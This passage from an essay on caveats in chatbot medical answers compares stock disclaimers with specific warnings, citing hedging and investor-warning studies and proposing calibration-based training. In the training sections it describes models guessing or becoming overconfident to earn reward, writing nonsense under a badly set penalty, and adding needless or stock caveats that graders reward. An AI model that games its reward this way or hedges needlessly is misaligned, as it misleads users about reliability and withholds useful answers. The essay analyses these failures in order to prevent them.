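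This would measure all four outcomes. The researchers could observe directly whether participants open the leaflet and what they decide about the tablets. Before the decision, they could ask participants how likely the answer is to be right and whether they would call a pharmacist. Half the participants should skip those questions, because the questions might themselves act as warnings. A recall question at the end would show who had noticed the disclaimer, but the main analysis should include everyone, whatever they answered. Excluding people who overlooked the disclaimer would measure its effect on attentive readers rather than on users in general.

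Detecting an improvement as large as disclaimer B's would take about 200 people in each of the four groups, and detecting a ten-point improvement in the gap would take more than 600. Most existing studies are far too small for that, which may be another reason their results are so uneven.

Field data would be better, because all of these experiments gave people a problem that wasn't their own. A user with a real headache may read a disclaimer less carefully than a paid volunteer would, or much more carefully if she is frightened. The closest evidence in this literature is a classroom study that Bo and colleagues cite, in which a simple reminder reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a language model. Students can often check their work, as with the logic questions, so the result may not apply to medical advice.

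Ordinary chat logs can't isolate the disclaimer's effect on users. Models add it more often for some questions and users than for others, so the people who see it differ from those who don't. Comparing logs from before and after an update that removes the disclaimer has a similar problem, because the update usually changes the answers too.

A developer could avoid both problems by removing the disclaimer from a random half of the answers that would have included it. It couldn't see who took the tablets, but it could count how many users went on to mention their age, kidneys or other medicines, and ask a sample of users the next day whether they had spoken to a pharmacist. It would also need clinicians to mark the answers, to tell whether a rise in calls to pharmacists meant that users had become better at spotting bad advice or just more nervous about all advice.

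## Writing caveats that say what is uncertain

A developer who deletes "I'm not a doctor" from the ibuprofen reply still has "yes, that is safe", which is still wrong for the woman of seventy-eight. She needed to hear about the water pill. A specific caveat would cover that, and there are five steps to writing one:

1. Find the claim in the answer that is most likely to be wrong.
2. Work out what information is missing.
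3. State what would change the answer, in terms the user can check.
4. Name the sign that should send her to a professional.
5. Decide whether a statement about the speaker's status adds anything.

### Rewriting the ibuprofen answer

"Yes, that is safe" makes at least two claims: that ibuprofen won't stop the lisinopril from working, and that it won't harm this user. One way to find the weak claim is to imagine that the answer was wrong and guess why. When an answer could be wrong in more than one way, severity has to count as well as likelihood. The kidney warning on RemedyRepack's label covers fewer people than the blood pressure warning, but it should come first because kidney failure is so much worse.

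The missing information is whether she belongs to one of those groups. Dehydration is the easiest to overlook, because it can happen to anyone. NIDDK's *Keeping Kidneys Safe*, a US government guide for patients, explains that flu or diarrhoea can lower the pressure in the kidneys, and that ibuprofen can then keep the kidneys from protecting themselves. So even a fit woman of forty may be at risk if she has a stomach bug.

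She also still has a headache. Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?* (2026) advises people on ramipril, another ACE inhibitor, to avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol if they need pain relief. A better reply would be:

> I'd hold off on the ibuprofen for now. Taken with lisinopril, it can damage your kidneys if you're elderly, take a water pill, have kidney problems, or are dehydrated, for instance after vomiting or diarrhoea. If any of that applies to you, it's best to ask a pharmacist before taking any. If not, an occasional dose is much less likely to harm you, but it can make your lisinopril less effective. Paracetamol is usually a better choice for a headache. If you've already taken ibuprofen and you're passing less urine than usual, you need medical advice urgently.

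| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Hold off" replaces "yes, that is safe" | The model doesn't have the facts to say yes, and waiting costs her little if she can take paracetamol |
| Four conditions | She can compare them with her own situation, and may know that she takes a water pill even if she has no idea how her kidneys are |
| A question | Her answer could settle what the model couldn't know |
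| A pharmacist, if a condition applies | The referral depends on her circumstances |
| Less urine than usual | The NHS lists this among the symptoms of kidney failure |
| No "I'm not a doctor" | She knows she is using a chatbot, and the sentence wouldn't change what she does |

The new reply is about a hundred words long, which is a drawback, since some people in the voice assistant experiment found even a one-sentence disclaimer too much. But only the first reply needs to be this long. If she answers that she is 78 and takes a water pill, the next reply can be "Don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees, because with your water pill and lisinopril it could damage your kidneys. Take paracetamol instead." This reply can leave out the list of conditions because she has said which ones apply.

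### A firm answer that needs no caveat

The same user later writes, "I forgot yesterday's lisinopril and it's nearly time for today's. Should I take two?" A good reply is "No. Skip the one you missed and take today's at the usual time. An extra dose can be dangerous."

This answer follows the NHS advice on missed doses, and the steps give no reason to add a caveat. The user has already said that her next dose is nearly due, which is the only fact that matters. Her age, her kidneys and her other tablets could make a double dose more dangerous, but the answer would still be no. The last sentence explains the answer without weakening it. She would need different advice if she had already taken both tablets, and the NHS tells patients who have done so to get help from its 111 service.

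A hedge would make this reply worse. "You should probably skip it" might lead her to take the second tablet, and a caveat about water pills would suggest that people who don't take them can take a double dose.

### Stronger warnings for investors

Research on advertisements for mutual funds, which pool many people's money to invest it, compares a stock warning with a more informative one. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, requires funds that advertise past returns to warn that these don't guarantee future returns and that investors could lose money. In *Worthless Warnings?*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested whether the warning has any effect.

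The participants were more than 500 business, law and undergraduate students at two universities, according to Dow Jones. CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?* describes how they looked at advertisements for funds with high past returns, some with no disclaimer and others with disclaimers of varying prominence. They then said how likely they were to invest and what returns they expected.

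The standard warning changed neither answer. A stronger version said that funds that had beaten their peers "generally do not outperform them in the future". It worked much better, although it didn't deter everyone.

The students already knew that nobody can guarantee a return. They could even have taken the standard warning to mean that a good record is a good sign, just not a promise. In seven experiments reported in *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) similarly found that investors understood the disclosure but still expected winning funds to keep winning, so plainer wording probably wouldn't have helped. "I'm not a doctor" likewise adds little for a user who already knows that she is talking to a program.

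Experience doesn't seem to fix this. In three experiments reported in *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton had 1,600 people choose between funds sixty times, with feedback. People kept chasing past performance even though they would have earned more by choosing funds with low fees. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' summary of two of the experiments reports that the standard disclaimer helped neither 400 experienced investors nor 596 people who had never invested. Those who had never invested did respond to a new disclaimer, quoted in Leeds University Business School's *'Past performance' disclaimer does not lead to good investment decisions*, which ends "funds with low fees have the highest future results". Like the line about paracetamol, it gives the reader a better option.

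These results apply only partly to chatbots. The stronger warnings also used the same wording for every fund. They could work because most readers had made the same mistake, expecting funds that had done well to keep doing well. Bad medical answers don't all share one mistake, so no fixed sentence could correct them all. Mercer and colleagues also conceded that their experiment probably overstated the effect of warnings, because students in a study read an advertisement more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

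Taha went further, asking Dow Jones why funds should be allowed to advertise their returns at all if a good disclosure is one that gets people to disregard them. Likewise, a model shouldn't write "yes, that is safe" if the purpose of its caveat is to stop the user from acting on that answer.

### "I'm not sure, but" in search answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on medical questions, a setting much closer to chatbot advice. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw replies from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers wrote by adapting real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight replies were wrong.

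One of the three groups saw only plain replies. For the other two, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in a randomly chosen half of the replies. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the assistant from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. The impersonal hedges changed these figures to 78% and 68%, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. People with no assistant did at least as well as any other group, with 74% correct, which isn't surprising given that the assistant was wrong half the time.

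Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the assistant was right, so we can work out from their figures how often people's final answers matched the assistant's in each case.

| Replies | Matched when the assistant was right | Matched when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies only | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| First-person group, unhedged replies | 92% | 56% | 36 points |
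| First-person group, hedged replies | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged replies | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged replies | 83% | 52% | 31 points |
| No assistant | 78% | 35% | 43 points |

The researchers call this split exploratory, and small differences between the gaps may mean nothing. The overall pattern is still encouraging, because people who saw a first-person hedge rejected more of the wrong answers and few additional right ones. The researchers also found no sign that hedging some replies made people trust the unhedged ones too much, which is a worry with any selective caveat.

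The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people said they based their answer on their own internet search for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedges can't have helped by showing which answers were wrong, because the researchers placed them at random.

The benefit of hedging therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges them all. If the first-person effects carried over exactly, users would reject about 8 more wrong answers and 27 more right ones than they would without hedges. Now suppose the model only uses the caveat from the earlier example, which has a likelihood ratio of 6 and appears on 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Users would then reject about 5 more wrong answers and 3 more right ones. A model that is usually right has to hedge selectively to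 improve more decisions than it worsens, at least if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The size of the effect also depends on the wording and on how researchers measure reliance. In trivia experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues found much smaller differences, partly because they counted everyone whose answer matched the assistant's, including people who would have chosen it anyway. In Zhou's results, reliance was between 0% and 8% for nearly every expression of serious doubt. Such phrases mostly lead people to ignore the answer, without helping the user on lisinopril know when to ignore it.

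Neither study tested a caveat that names a missing fact, and Kim's participants answered assigned questions about other people's health. Still, the results suggest that doubt attached to a claim can change what people decide, as long as they have somewhere to check the claim.

Hedging also made people less willing to use the assistant. On a five-point scale, the first-person group averaged 2.91 and the group with plain replies 3.25. One participant called the assistant "very non-committal". A company that trains its models on user approval would therefore have a reason to remove such hedges, even though they improved people's answers.

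### Training a model to know when it is unsure

A developer can put the five steps in a system prompt, but a model that can't distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones will follow them badly. Some common training methods make this worse. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce answers that earn more reward, often 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

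The alternative is to score the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. This requires a proper scoring rule, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines as one that gives the best expected score when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. A common example is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

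| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model gets its best score by stating 70%. Its score also improves if it states higher confidence for the answers that are more likely to be right, which average calibration doesn't measure. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% has an average penalty of 0.09. If it were six times as likely to attach the caveat to a wrong answer as to a right one, and stated 60% for answers with the caveat and about 95% for the rest, its average penalty would fall to 0.074.

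*Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues that uses this idea. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence. The reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule. For a particular class of scoring rules, this reward provably favours both the most likely answer and an honest confidence level.

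The choice of scoring rule affects whether a model should give its best answer. Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence, and its best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and states 30%, it averages 0.09 points (0.30 minus 0.21). Writing obvious nonsense and stating 0% earns exactly 0, so the model should give its best answer. But if the developer doubles the penalty, the best answer averages -0.12, and the model would do better to write nonsense and state 0%.

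Two other methods adapt the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it to the probabilities a model assigns to the confidence levels it could write next, and proves that the model scores best by putting all of its probability on the level closest to its true chance of being right. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward for when the developer only learns how the chosen option turned out. The reward is 1 or 0 for the model's choice, minus the probability the model had given that choice, and on average it pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score. Where the right answer is already known, the paper recommends applying the scoring rule directly, because that reaches the same result with less noise.

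These proofs show what behavior the training rewards, but they don't guarantee that a real model will learn it, or that the model will do as well on questions unlike its training data. They also cover only a single confidence number, so a model could learn to say "60%" about ibuprofen without learning to mention water pills.

An older method comes closer to rewarding the caveat itself. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts people made after reading a model's text. They trained the model with simulated readers, then checked the results with real people. The readers' forecasts became better calibrated, and the text was about as accurate as that of strong models trained for factual accuracy, or more so. The improvement carried over to science questions, and to writing biographies without further training. The models in that comparison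 are now old, but scoring readers' forecasts still makes sense for caveats, because a caveat is only useful if it changes what the reader believes.

### Giving no credit to a constant sentence

A developer could adapt this to the ibuprofen question by giving the reader the patient cards from the experiment proposed earlier. The reader should know how often the model is right but nothing about medicines. After each reply, the reader forecasts whether ibuprofen is safe for the patient on the card. The correct answer is "safe" for the half of the cards that describe the forty-year-old woman and "not safe" for the half that describe the seventy-eight-year-old woman.

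| Reply | Forecast of "safe" at 40 | Forecast of "safe" at 78 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that is safe." | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| "I'm not a doctor, but yes, that is safe." | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| "Yes, unless you're elderly or take a water pill." | 90% | 10% | 0.01 |

The reward for a caveat is the amount by which it reduces the penalty, so the stock disclaimer gets no reward and the specific caveat gets 0.24. This requires the reader to start with the right overall error rate. If she started by trusting 90% of answers and that was too many, a sentence that only made her more suspicious in general would reduce the penalty, and the model would learn to add it to every answer.

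The developer then needs to test the model on subjects left out of its training, because Liu and Cohan found that hedges matched internal confidence much less closely on new sets of questions. A model trained on drug interactions might be tested on tenancy law, for example, where the missing fact could be the date on a contract. The developer should measure the likelihood ratio there too.

### How specific caveats go wrong

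A model can overuse any sentence that earns a reward. If it has learned to mention kidneys, it may start adding "this may not apply if you have kidney problems" to every answer about medicines, including one about a missed dose. The caveat would sound specific but would have become a stock disclaimer. One test is to swap caveats between answers. If graders can't tell that a caveat came from a different answer, it is probably too general. Another test is to supply the missing fact. If the user has said that her kidneys are healthy and the model still adds the caveat, it isn't using the information she gave.

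A model can also hedge every answer. The Brier score discourages this, since a model that is right 90% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.25 if it always states 50%, but 0.09 if it always states 90%. But a grader who gives points for each caveat can still reward needless hedging, as the existing rubrics show. Tests should include plenty of questions with firm answers, like the one about the missed dose, and count every needless caveat as a fault.

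The hardest failure to detect occurs when a model is wrong about where its answer is likely to be wrong. If it hasn't learned that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, it might warn the woman of seventy-eight about an upset stomach and not mention her water pill. She could reasonably conclude that the warning covered the risks and that she only had to eat something first. A bad specific caveat can therefore do more harm than "I'm not a doctor", which doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the risks.

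Incomplete lists of risks cause a similar problem. If the rewritten reply had mentioned only age, water pills and kidney problems, a woman of forty with diarrhoea would have read it as permission to take the medicine. Adding "there may be other risks" doesn't solve this, because that sentence could be added to any answer too. The model would do better to take the list from the medicine's label and cite the label, so that the user can check it. For well-known dangers such as drug interactions, a developer shouldn't rely on the model to detect gaps in its knowledge when it could look up the answer.

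### When "I'm not a doctor" should stay

A statement that a model is answering is useful when the user is wrong, or likely to be wrong, about who is answering. Suppose a clinic's website has a chat window where nurses answer during the day and a model answers at night. A patient describes chest pain and writes, "Thank you, nurse, I'll wait to hear from you." The model should tell her at once that it is a computer program, that no nurse has read her message, and that she should call an ambulance. If it leaves out the first two points, she could lose time waiting for a nurse to reply.

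Role-play is a similar case. A medical student may ask a model to act as a consultant so that she can practise presenting a patient. Reminders in every reply that the model isn't a doctor would ruin the exercise, so one at the start is enough. If she then asks about a lump in her own neck, the model should drop the role and say that it isn't a doctor and can't examine her. A product that gives its chatbot a doctor's name and a white coat needs the reminder more often, because the design encourages users to think they are talking to a doctor.

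First-person hedges could conceivably make an assistant seem more human, since "I'm not sure" sounds like a person talking. Kim and colleagues checked for this and found that participants rated the assistant as no more human with the hedges than without them.

The statement "An AI chatbot wrote this" can also help when a user forwards an answer, because the recipient may assume that it came from a pharmacist. It would correct that mistake better than "I'm not a doctor", which leaves open the possibility that a nurse wrote the answer.
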